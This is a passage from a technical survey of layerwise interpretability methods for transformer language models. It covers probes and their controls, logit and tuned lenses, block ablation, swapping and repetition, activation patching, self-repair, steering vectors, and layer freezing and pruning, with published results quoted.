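The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the cumulative probes for a three-block model score 60, 80, 85 and 85. The improvements are 20, 5 and 0, so the expected layer is (20 + 10)/25 = 1.2. If the full probe's weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, its centre of gravity is 2.3. Most of the improvement comes from the first block, but the full probe gives the most weight to the output of the last.

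BERT showed a similar gap. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in blocks 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in blocks 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the probes could guess many easy cases from shallow statistics. Both measures still gave the same broad order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was more spread out.

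Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic-role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned that it covered one model and did not show how BERT uses the information.

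Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements but disputed the interpretation, arguing that a task can appear late because its examples involve words that are far apart. They found that the expected layer of several tasks rose with context length, the distance between the first and last word involved. At every range of context lengths, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than recognising named entities. But if the test set contained only dependencies spanning at least nine tokens and entities spanning three to five, dependency parsing appeared to come later.

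Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks by choosing a different mixture of lengths for each task. Many of these mixtures are artificial, so 196 overstates the uncertainty for ordinary text. But giving two tasks the same realistic distribution of lengths also shrank one difference between tasks by 86%, made another more than 50 times larger, and in some cases reversed the order.

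Other work also found less orderly results. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT and found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over different parts of the network. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which probes models for analogies, cites Niu and colleagues (2022), who argued that reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. But *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the original idea, that syntax comes before semantics, as the emerging consensus for large language models, and partly confirms it with geometric methods. The evidence fits a tendency for syntax to come first across many examples better than it fits a fixed sequence of steps.

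### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to probes is that a probe may learn the task from its training labels even when the model has computed little of the answer. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag. In Tenney and colleagues' data, probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the embeddings alone.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed directly measuring a probe's ability to memorise. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. If "run" gets the tag for adverbs, the probe must label every "run" as an adverb. Since the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. Selectivity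 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. For comparison, they ran ELMo's trained embeddings through an untrained recurrent network.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
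| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

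Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers, since layer 1 is slightly more accurate but layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there, even if it doesn't represent parts of speech better. Layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network but 10.8 points more selective. Selectivity doesn't show which layer represents parts of speech better, because it depends on both accuracy on the real task and how easily the probe can memorise words.

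The choice of control also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on them. By this measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

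*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the study also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It compares the main and control probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain the results.

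### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Accuracy also doesn't show how much training or how large a probe was needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Because Bob doesn't have the trained probe, the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

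One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without using the hidden states, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

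Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. At one depth, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on the first block, so the remaining 900 labels take 137 bits and the total is 237. At another depth, the probe gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, so the total is 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the code for the first depth is about half as long because the property was easier to learn there.

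Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges directly for the probe's weights. The cost is

KL(β‖α) − E[log₂ p(labels)],

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. A weight that needs to be precise costs more bits. This method also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's embedding layer, where the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Code lengths gave a more sensible result. Under the variational code, the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. After pruning, the probe for random tags had 214 and 137 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for real tags had only 33 and 49.

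Code length also ranked layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, ELMo's layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another the order reversed (97.38% against 97.48%). The code was clearly shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds. In the main experiment it was 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 for layer 2.

The two codes don't always agree. On a coreference task, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained layer 2 than for a network with random layers (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65). Researchers must also choose the type of probe. Code length depends on the size of the dataset, because it includes the extra bits needed to learn from limited data, so it is best for comparing depths on the same labels.

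### What a depth adds to the embedding

Selectivity and code length don't distinguish information a block has computed from information already in the embedding. Suppose a hidden state encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. An ordinary probe would do worse on this state than on the embedding, because most words are unambiguous, even though the state contains exactly the information the embedding lacks. *Conditional probing* avoids this problem by giving the probe both the hidden state and the embedding.

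The study applied conditional probing to the question Hewitt and Liang had raised about ELMo. In an ordinary comparison with the embedding, layer 1 had 0.20 more bits of usable information about broad parts of speech, and layer 2 had 0.16 more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap between the layers came from layer 2 losing information that was in the embedding. In RoBERTa, a 12-block successor to BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decline mainly affected information already available in the embedding, while information derived from context persisted into much deeper layers. Conditional probing barely changed the results for named entities and sentiment.

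Conditional probing removes one source of confusion when comparing depths, but its results still depend on the type of probe, and it does not measure how much data the probe needs. *Conditional probing* notes that researchers can combine the method with description length to cover both.

### The best depth for a task

Engineers often use a model's last hidden state to sort, search or compare texts. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks in *Layer by Layer* (2025). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for BERT, decoder models such as Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the model's training objective, while intermediate layers discard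 noise without compressing the input too much.

Picking the best depth after seeing the results favours intermediate layers, because there are many of them and only one last layer. Using a fixed depth avoids this bias. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares the usual last-layer probe with one at 60% of the depth, across nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The 60% probe did better on 21 of 24 tasks and in 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task. However, it used the normalised state inside the block, while the last-layer probe used the residual stream, so depth may not account for the whole improvement.

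Probes on middle layers don't always outperform probes on the last layer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a request. Probes on the middle layer had a higher AUROC than probes on the last layer in four of six models and a lower one in the other two, with differences of at most 0.028. A probe that read all layers together did best on every model, with an AUROC of 0.894 to 0.957. Its many additional inputs may explain this, but the result also fits the paper's interpretation that the information is distributed across the network.

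A single best layer can suggest more precision than the data support. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) reports that the best layer varies between datasets, but the three peaks it names are all either 13 or 15 layers from the end. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) therefore also records the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best, and how far the last layer falls behind. It breaks down 617 curves by task, probe type and how a text's hidden states are reduced to one vector (for example, by averaging them or taking the last) to show which combinations peak early, in the middle or late.

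### Where probes and vocabulary readers differ

How much information a vocabulary reader misses depends on which tokens the researcher keeps. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere in the image. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from either a full hidden state or only the tuned lens's scores for certain tokens at every depth. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

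| Input to the probe | Type of image noise (accuracy) | Colour of the queried object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33% | 12% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best depth | 100% | 85% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "Yes" and "No" only | 100% | 62% | 1.13 |
| Tuned lens, all variants of yes and no | 100% | 84% | 0.74 |
| Final scores, "Yes" and "No" only | 37% | 14% | 1.78 |

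The lens scores for two tokens were enough to identify the type of noise, which affects the model's answer, but they lost much of the information about colour and the number of other objects. Adding the scores for spelling variants such as "NO" recovered most of the lost information. Researchers lose information when they look at only a few scores. The complete set usually preserves nearly everything in the normalised state, because the unembedding has far more rows than a hidden state has dimensions. Even when the scores contain the number of other objects, no high-ranking word shows it, and Fedzechkina and colleagues needed a probe to recover it.

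Lens readings can also be more useful to a classifier than hidden states. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. On LLaMA 2 13B, a classifier using logit-lens features reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for one using the best layer's hidden state. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden state did better, with 78.2% against 75.1%. The lens features covered every layer and token position, while the hidden state came from one layer at one position, which may partly explain the lens features' advantage on LLaMA.

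Even when two readers find a similar amount of information overall, they may find it in different examples. Ruscio and Thompson compared three readers on questions that models answered wrongly, counting the correct answer as readable if it scored above every decoy in the middle layers. The readers were the logit lens, a tuned reader that used a linear map fitted to predict the final hidden state, and a probe trained to score correct answers above decoys. The tuned reader and the probe were trained on 1,500 questions separate from the 500 in the test.

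Across eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the correct answer was readable in 23.2% to 41.8% of failures with the logit lens, 33.3% to 42.5% with the tuned reader, and 27.2% to 30.8% with the probe. A control probe trained on randomly chosen "correct" answers flagged 10.0% to 14.9% of failures, close to the one in nine expected by chance. The probe exceeded this control by at least 13.8 percentage points on every model, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

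The readers overlapped much less in which answers they flagged as readable. The Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both readers flag divided by the number that at least one flags. If two readers flag 150 failures each and share 100, the overlap is 100/200, or 0.5. The overlap between the logit lens and the tuned reader ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. All three readers flagged the answer as readable in only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures.

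The three readers still agree more often than they would by chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, they flagged 36.0%, 42.5% and 30.2% of failures. If they had flagged failures independently, about 4.6% would have been flagged by all three, but 13.4% were. The overall rates are good evidence that models sometimes give a wrong answer while the right one is readable in their hidden states, but whether the right answer is found for a particular question often depends on the reader.

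## Removing, swapping and patching blocks

Lenses, output heads and probes leave the model running normally, so they can find information that no later block uses, such as the leftover bits in the toy network that multiplies two bits. To test whether a model uses something, a researcher has to change it and run the remaining blocks.

The researcher runs the model with and without the change, then compares the outputs. Common measures are the KL divergence between them, the share of positions where the top-ranked token stays the same, and the change in the score difference between two candidate answers. A large effect shows that the output depends on the changed part for those inputs, but the size of the effect also depends on what replaces that part.

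### What each intervention changes

Skipping block ℓ, also called zero ablation, sets F_ℓ to zero. The later blocks still run, but their outputs may change because the hidden state they receive lacks block ℓ's contribution.

Mean ablation replaces F_ℓ with its average over a dataset. This keeps any constant that later blocks rely on and removes only what varies from input to input. Resample ablation inserts the same block's output on an unrelated text.

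Swapping runs two neighbouring blocks in the opposite order. If A normally comes before B, the two orders give

h + F_A(h) + F_B(h + F_A(h)) and h + F_B(h) + F_A(h + F_B(h)).

Swapping two neighbouring blocks leaves the result unchanged if neither block's output depends on what the other has written. A swap therefore tests whether the blocks depend on each other while keeping both of their contributions.

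Repeating means running a range of blocks twice, with the second pass starting from the hidden states the first produced. In the toy network, repeating block 3 adds the product to dimension 1 a second time, which raises the network's confidence in the right answer from 98.2% to 99.97% without calculating anything new. Swapping blocks 2 and 3 makes block 3 run before the product exists, so it copies a zero and the network gives even odds.

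### Deleting and swapping single blocks

Large models tolerate such changes far better than the toy network. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) skipped each block and swapped each neighbouring pair, one at a time, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 blocks. On a million tokens of text, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. Models with more blocks were more robust.

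The first block was an exception, because skipping or moving it made the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues conclude that this block works more like an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, the first feed-forward part takes only the current token as input, and every later block depends on its output. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage to Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely unchanged.

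In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring blocks did less harm than deleting one. This fits the idea that neighbouring blocks mostly add separate contributions, and Lad and colleagues take it as evidence that some of the blocks' operations can run in either order. They could not determine why GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Possible reasons are that GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which may encourage redundancy, and that each of its blocks holds fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. The averages may hide kinds of token for which a single block is essential.

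### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combines pieces of words and names | the first block is indispensable, and early attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds up information about meaning and context | probes improve quickly, but logit-lens readings barely approach the output |
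| Prediction ensembling | turns this information into candidate next tokens | many feed-forward units raise the scores of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | removes candidates and adjusts confidence | units that lower particular scores outnumber those that raise them |

Feed-forward units can be classified by multiplying each unit's output weights by the unembedding. Units that strongly raise a few tokens' scores appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Units that lower scores dominate the last few blocks. In GPT-2 XL, probes that combined several such units predicted whether the next token would be "ing" better than any single-unit probe of the same kind, and sometimes better than the model itself. This supports the idea that many units contribute to each prediction, so losing one block does little damage.

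The deletions and swaps support a special role for the first block and, in some models, the last, but they don't distinguish the two middle stages. The evidence for the boundary between those stages comes from the logit lens and from unit weights projected through the unembedding. Both measures miss predictions that earlier blocks encode in another form, so some of the apparent transition halfway through the network could be a change in how predictions are encoded. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and expect individual tokens to follow more varied paths.

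### Running the middle blocks out of order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) changed many blocks at once. They compare the middle blocks to painters on an assembly line who can each add strokes to a canvas in almost any state. They mainly tested Llama 2 models, which stayed frozen, and BERT, whose standard evaluation included some fine-tuning that could help it adapt to the changes.

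One set of experiments kept the first and last few blocks in place and altered a growing number in between. Benchmark scores fell gradually as more of the middle blocks were skipped. Running those blocks in reverse did less harm than skipping them, and running them in random order did less still. A random order keeps about half of all pairs of blocks in their original sequence, while a reversal keeps none. The blocks evidently contribute something useful even when they run out of order.

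The worst variant by far replaced the middle blocks with copies of the central one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks share a way of encoding information but perform different functions. Another, simpler cause of the failure may be that adding nearly the same update many times pushes the hidden state far outside its normal range.

They also ran the middle blocks in parallel, giving all of them the same hidden state and averaging the results. With M blocks this produces

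h + (1/M) Σ F_i(h),

so each block's contribution shrinks by a factor of M. Scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and parallel running did better overall than skipping. Feeding the average back through the same blocks three times helped considerably, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues had predicted an improvement because some blocks might add their part only after others have added theirs. The formula suggests another reason, which is that repeated passes restore the size of the total update.

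Scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes, while scores on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag fell more slowly. We would expect this if the model carries out steps of reasoning in a particular order within a single pass. Answer length may also matter, because one wrong token can spoil the long written answers that GSM8K requires, whereas in HellaSwag the model only chooses an ending. But ARC is multiple-choice too, so answer length can't explain the whole pattern.

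### Running blocks twice

Repeating a range of middle blocks can improve a model. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on Qwen2-72B, which has 80 blocks. The modified model runs blocks 0 to 51, then blocks 45 to 79, so seven blocks run twice. The weights are unchanged, although storing the repeated blocks as separate copies increases the parameter count from 72 to 78 billion.

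Ng chose this range by testing every possible contiguous range, more than 3,200, on a few very hard arithmetic questions and on questions about how strongly a person in a given scenario would feel certain emotions. He then applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to a public leaderboard that uses six other benchmarks, where it took first place. The average score rose by 2.61%, with the largest gains on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning (17.72%), and on difficult mathematics (8.16%). The score for following instructions fell by 2.05%.

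These are relative changes. In absolute terms, calculated from the published scores, the average rose by about 1.1 points, from 43.6 to 44.75, and MuSR by about 3.6 points, from 20.1 to 23.7. The search could not have fitted the leaderboard's questions, because they were not used to choose the blocks. But these are single scores without error estimates, so we can conclude little from the smaller differences.

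Ng argued that early blocks translate the input into an abstract form, middle blocks reason in that form, and late blocks translate the result back into text. On this view, a group of middle blocks can run again because its output resembles its usual input. He also argued that the group works as a unit, since repeating a single block almost never helped.

His follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, supports the first idea better than the second. As before, repeating middle blocks raised scores on Ng's own tests, this time in Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-block model from 2026. Repeating block 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.0945, about 94% of the 0.1009 gained by repeating blocks 26 to 33. Both gains were measured on 139 scenarios. On the 16 scenarios used in the earlier search, no single-block repeat had gained more than 0.0131, which shows how unreliable the small test was. The gains on the 139 scenarios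 may also be somewhat inflated, because Ng picked the best of 397 candidates using the same questions that measured their improvement.

Other work finds benefits from repeating different parts of the model. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, repeated only attention parts and often got significant improvements from repeating the initial ones. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained extra blocks during training, so training history may affect which models benefit. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proposes blending the results of repeated passes to keep the hidden state stable. These findings don't show that a repeated block performs the next step of a calculation, because a second pass might only strengthen an existing result, as in the toy network.

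### Copying hidden states between runs

Activation patching makes a more specific change, replacing part of one run with the corresponding part of another:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum.
2. Run the first prompt and save a hidden state, or the output of one block, at a chosen depth and position.
3. Run the second prompt, but insert the saved vector at the corresponding point.
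4. Let the remaining blocks run, and measure how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer.
5. Repeat for other depths and positions.

If s is the score of the first answer minus that of the second, the share of the difference that the patch carries over is

(s_patched − s_second) / (s_first − s_second).

For example, if s is 5 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, a patch that raises the second prompt's value to 3 carries over (3 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 75%, of the difference.

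Patching the last position at the final depth always gives 100%, because that hidden state determines the output. The useful evidence is how early the effect appears and at which positions. Patching a whole hidden state tests everything earlier blocks have added there, while patching F_ℓ tests only what block ℓ adds.

A patch can reveal only information that differs between the two prompts. Suppose the toy network receives the bits (+1, +1) in one run and (+1, −1) in the other. Copying the second bit at depth 1 from one run into the other fully reproduces the first run's answer, but copying the first bit changes nothing because it is the same in both runs. A researcher who tried only this pair might wrongly conclude that the first bit doesn't matter.

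The copied vector may also contain more than the information the researcher wants to test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why Pythia models score below chance at choosing between names during a period of training. In one experiment, the target prompt repeats a name and a matched control prompt doesn't. The study replaces the first feed-forward part's output on the target prompt with its output on the control prompt. This can show that the part is an important early source of information about repetition, but not that it specifically detects duplicates, because the patch replaces its entire output.

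The effect of a change can also reverse during training. In the same study's 2.8-billion-parameter model, replacing the repeated name in the text itself improved the score difference by 0.456 at the low point but reduced it by 4.076 in the fully trained model.

Narrower interventions, such as the Jacobian-lens swaps of "spider" and "ant", change only a few directions in the hidden state. They give more specific evidence when they work, but they can miss other copies of the same information.

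### Why ablation misjudges importance

Deleting a component may have little effect because later ones make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect (DE) is its direct logit attribution for the correct next token. After a resample ablation,

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δ means the change that the ablation causes. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to about zero but the final score drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judged by the ablation alone, the head would seem less than half as important as its direct effect suggests.

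Many heads in the later blocks of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 7B showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correction was larger than the original loss, so the model did better without the head. These results are for single heads, but the paper notes that earlier research on whole layers also found no clear relation between direct effects and the results of ablation.

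Some self-repair requires no reaction from later blocks. Removing a head often makes the final hidden state smaller, and the last normalisation compensates by scaling up everything that remains. If S is the normalisation's divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then for a head that feeds only the output step

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE.

If the original score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct loss is 0.5, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly 40% of the direct loss. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

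Later feed-forward parts also help compensate for a removed head. Some of their units normally erase part of what the head writes, so they erase less when it is gone. This compensation doesn't require a backup mechanism that detects the damage.

Ablation can also make a block look more important than it is, because later blocks may work poorly on hidden states they never received in training. This is why skipping block 1 raised the toy network's loss to 2.02, which is worse than an even guess.

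Mean ablation has the same problem. A bit that is +1 and −1 equally often averages 0, a value it never takes, so mean ablation of block 1 gives the same loss of 2.02. Resampling uses realistic values, but the network then produces a confident answer for a different pair of bits, and the loss is again 2.02. The choice of replacement matters more when a block's average output is far from zero or its contributions are closely tied to the rest of the hidden state.

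### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with lens readings on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last token of prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without examples. The difference is called a function vector, and Nadaf added multiples of it to the hidden states of new prompts.

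The clearest case is naming a country's capital with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 8% of bare questions correctly, and 84% when it saw five examples first. Steering reached 88.0% accuracy with the best prompt template and the vector added at block 4, and averaged 66.5% over eight templates. Even at the best depth, the logit lens and Nadaf's tuned lens each placed the correct token among its top ten predictions in only 5.6% of cases.

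The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the lenses were applied to the unsteered model, which rarely gives the right answer itself. Applying them to the steered model is a better test, but the logit lens still reached only 0.078 at its best depth. This is puzzling, since a lens at the last depth should reproduce the model's output, and the steered model usually answers correctly. The scoring may explain some of the mismatch. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the capital's first token at a single position.

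Nadaf used the tuned lens to check whether the answer was present in a form that the unembedding couldn't read. But his translators were diagonal:

T_ℓ(h) = (1 + δ_ℓ) ⊙ h + b_ℓ.

Such a map can rescale or shift each dimension, but it can't move information from one dimension to another, so it can't undo a rotation. In the toy network at depth 2, a diagonal translator would miss the product because it can't copy dimension 2 into dimension 1, as the full matrix that Belrose and colleagues use can. The restriction makes a negative result weaker, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because the reader has fewer ways to succeed. Whether an ordinary tuned lens or any other linear reader could find the capital remains open.

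A nonlinear probe did find some of this information. At block 2, the correct token was among the probe's top ten in 39.6% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf counted ten in which steering worked but the logit lens failed. The nonlinear probe recovered information in five of these. In the other five, its score was either too low or not meaningfully better than its control's, though a different probe might succeed.

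The models also differed in how steering changed the readings. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, adding the vector for naming an object's colour raised the logit lens's accuracy from 0.012 to 0.918, because the intervention put the answer in a form the unembedding can read. For capitals on Llama, steering hardly changed the reading, so someone monitoring the model with this lens could have missed the intervention.

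### Finding a computation and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that patching results showing where a model retrieves a fact were a poor guide to which block's weights to change to edit that fact. Edits could succeed in blocks where patching had shown little effect. Lad and colleagues cite the study among work suggesting that facts can be spread across layers.

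Patching identifies where the original network carries information, while an edit only has to produce the desired output, so the two locations can differ even in a network that stores nothing twice. In the toy network, patching shows that the product first appears in block 2. But an engineer could reverse every answer by making block 1 write −a instead of a, making block 2 write the negative of the product, or making block 3 copy the product with the opposite sign.

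Similarly, the best depth for steering can differ from the depth at which patching recovers accuracy. Nadaf patched hidden states from runs steered with one template's vector into runs steered with another's, to find the depth at which this recovered at least half of the accuracy. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this depth was blocks 24 to 32 for the tasks with high recovery, but steering worked best at block 11.5 on average. The two depths were closer together in the other models.

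## How retraining changes what is being measured

In many layerwise studies, researchers retrain the blocks themselves after freezing, deleting or copying some of them. This changes the hidden states, whereas training only an output head leaves them as they were in the original model. The results therefore partly show what training can build from the blocks that remain.

The toy network that multiplies two bits shows how large the difference can be. Ablation showed that its output depends on all three blocks, but a network with one block could do the same task. Its attention part would collect both bits, and its feed-forward part would multiply them and write the product into dimension 1, where the unembedding reads it. Successfully training such a network would not show that the original finishes computing its output at depth 1, or that its other two blocks do nothing.

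### Freezing the first layers and retraining the rest

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network to sort photographs into 500 classes, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. For each n from 1 to 7, they then copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights on the same photographs.

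With one or two frozen layers, the new network did as well as the original. Accuracy dropped with three frozen layers, was lowest with four and five, and had nearly recovered with six. The frozen layers must have contained everything the task required, because the original upper layers had reached 62.5% accuracy from the same features. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had co-adapted, meaning they had come to depend on each other in ways the upper layers could not relearn alone. When the copied layers were also trained, accuracy returned to about its original level.

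A poor result from retrained upper layers doesn't show that the frozen state lacks information. Training more layers doesn't necessarily help either. Retraining four layers above a frozen fourth layer worked worse than retraining only the last one.

The experiment was a control for another one, in which the copied layers came from a network trained on a different set of 500 classes. Accuracy fell there too. The same-task control showed that for n = 3 to 5, most of the loss came from separating co-adapted layers. At n = 6 and 7, the features' specialisation to their original task mattered more.

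This network had no residual connections, so its middle layers may have depended on each other more than a transformer's blocks do. Results from transformers also suggest that freezing early blocks does little harm if the later blocks continue training from their existing weights. *LayerLock* (Erdogan, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) froze the first blocks of a 16-block video transformer partway through training and continued to train the rest. It could freeze shallow blocks earlier than deep ones and still end with nearly the same loss. The later blocks had already learned to work with the frozen ones, and freezing did not undo that.

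Adding untrained blocks is harder. Li, Fung and Huang (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Incremental Training of Large Language Models*, built 12-block GPT-2 models in stages. At each stage they trained new blocks on top of frozen ones, then trained all the blocks together. After using as much computation as 10,000 steps of ordinary training, every staged model had a higher loss than the ordinary one. The four-stage model caught up only after much more training.

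### Comparing a truncated model with a shallow one

Suppose a researcher cuts a 32-block model after block 16, trains a new output head and gets a loss of 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the full model. It is tempting to say that the last 16 blocks are worth 0.6 nats. But the first 16 blocks learned to prepare hidden states for later blocks, while a 16-block model trained from scratch has to finish its prediction by block 16. If such a model reaches a loss of 3.0, then

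C_cut − C_full = (C_cut − C_shallow) + (C_shallow − C_full) = 0.4 + 0.2.

The extra depth improves the best result reached in training by only 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from stopping partway through a model whose computation was spread over 32 blocks. This assumes that the new head is well trained, since an undertrained head would inflate the 0.4.

Shallower models can score almost as well as deeper ones trained on the same data. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models of different depths on the same data for 100,000 steps. A 32-block model averaged 49.4% on five benchmarks, and a 16-block model of the same width averaged 48.2%. In a pair of smaller models, the one with 24 blocks averaged 47.7% and the one with 16 blocks averaged 46.8%. If deleting half the blocks of the 32-block model and thoroughly retraining the rest gave a score within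 about a point of the original, that would be almost no evidence of what the deleted blocks had done. These models are small and were trained on only 10 billion tokens, so extra depth may improve scores more in larger models with longer training.

### Pruning and healing

Engineers prune a model by deleting some of its blocks, which makes it smaller and faster. They often follow pruning with healing, a short period of further training. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) pruned seven models from 2023, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 blocks.

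To remove n consecutive blocks, they looked for the range whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. They measured this by the angular distance at the last token of each text,

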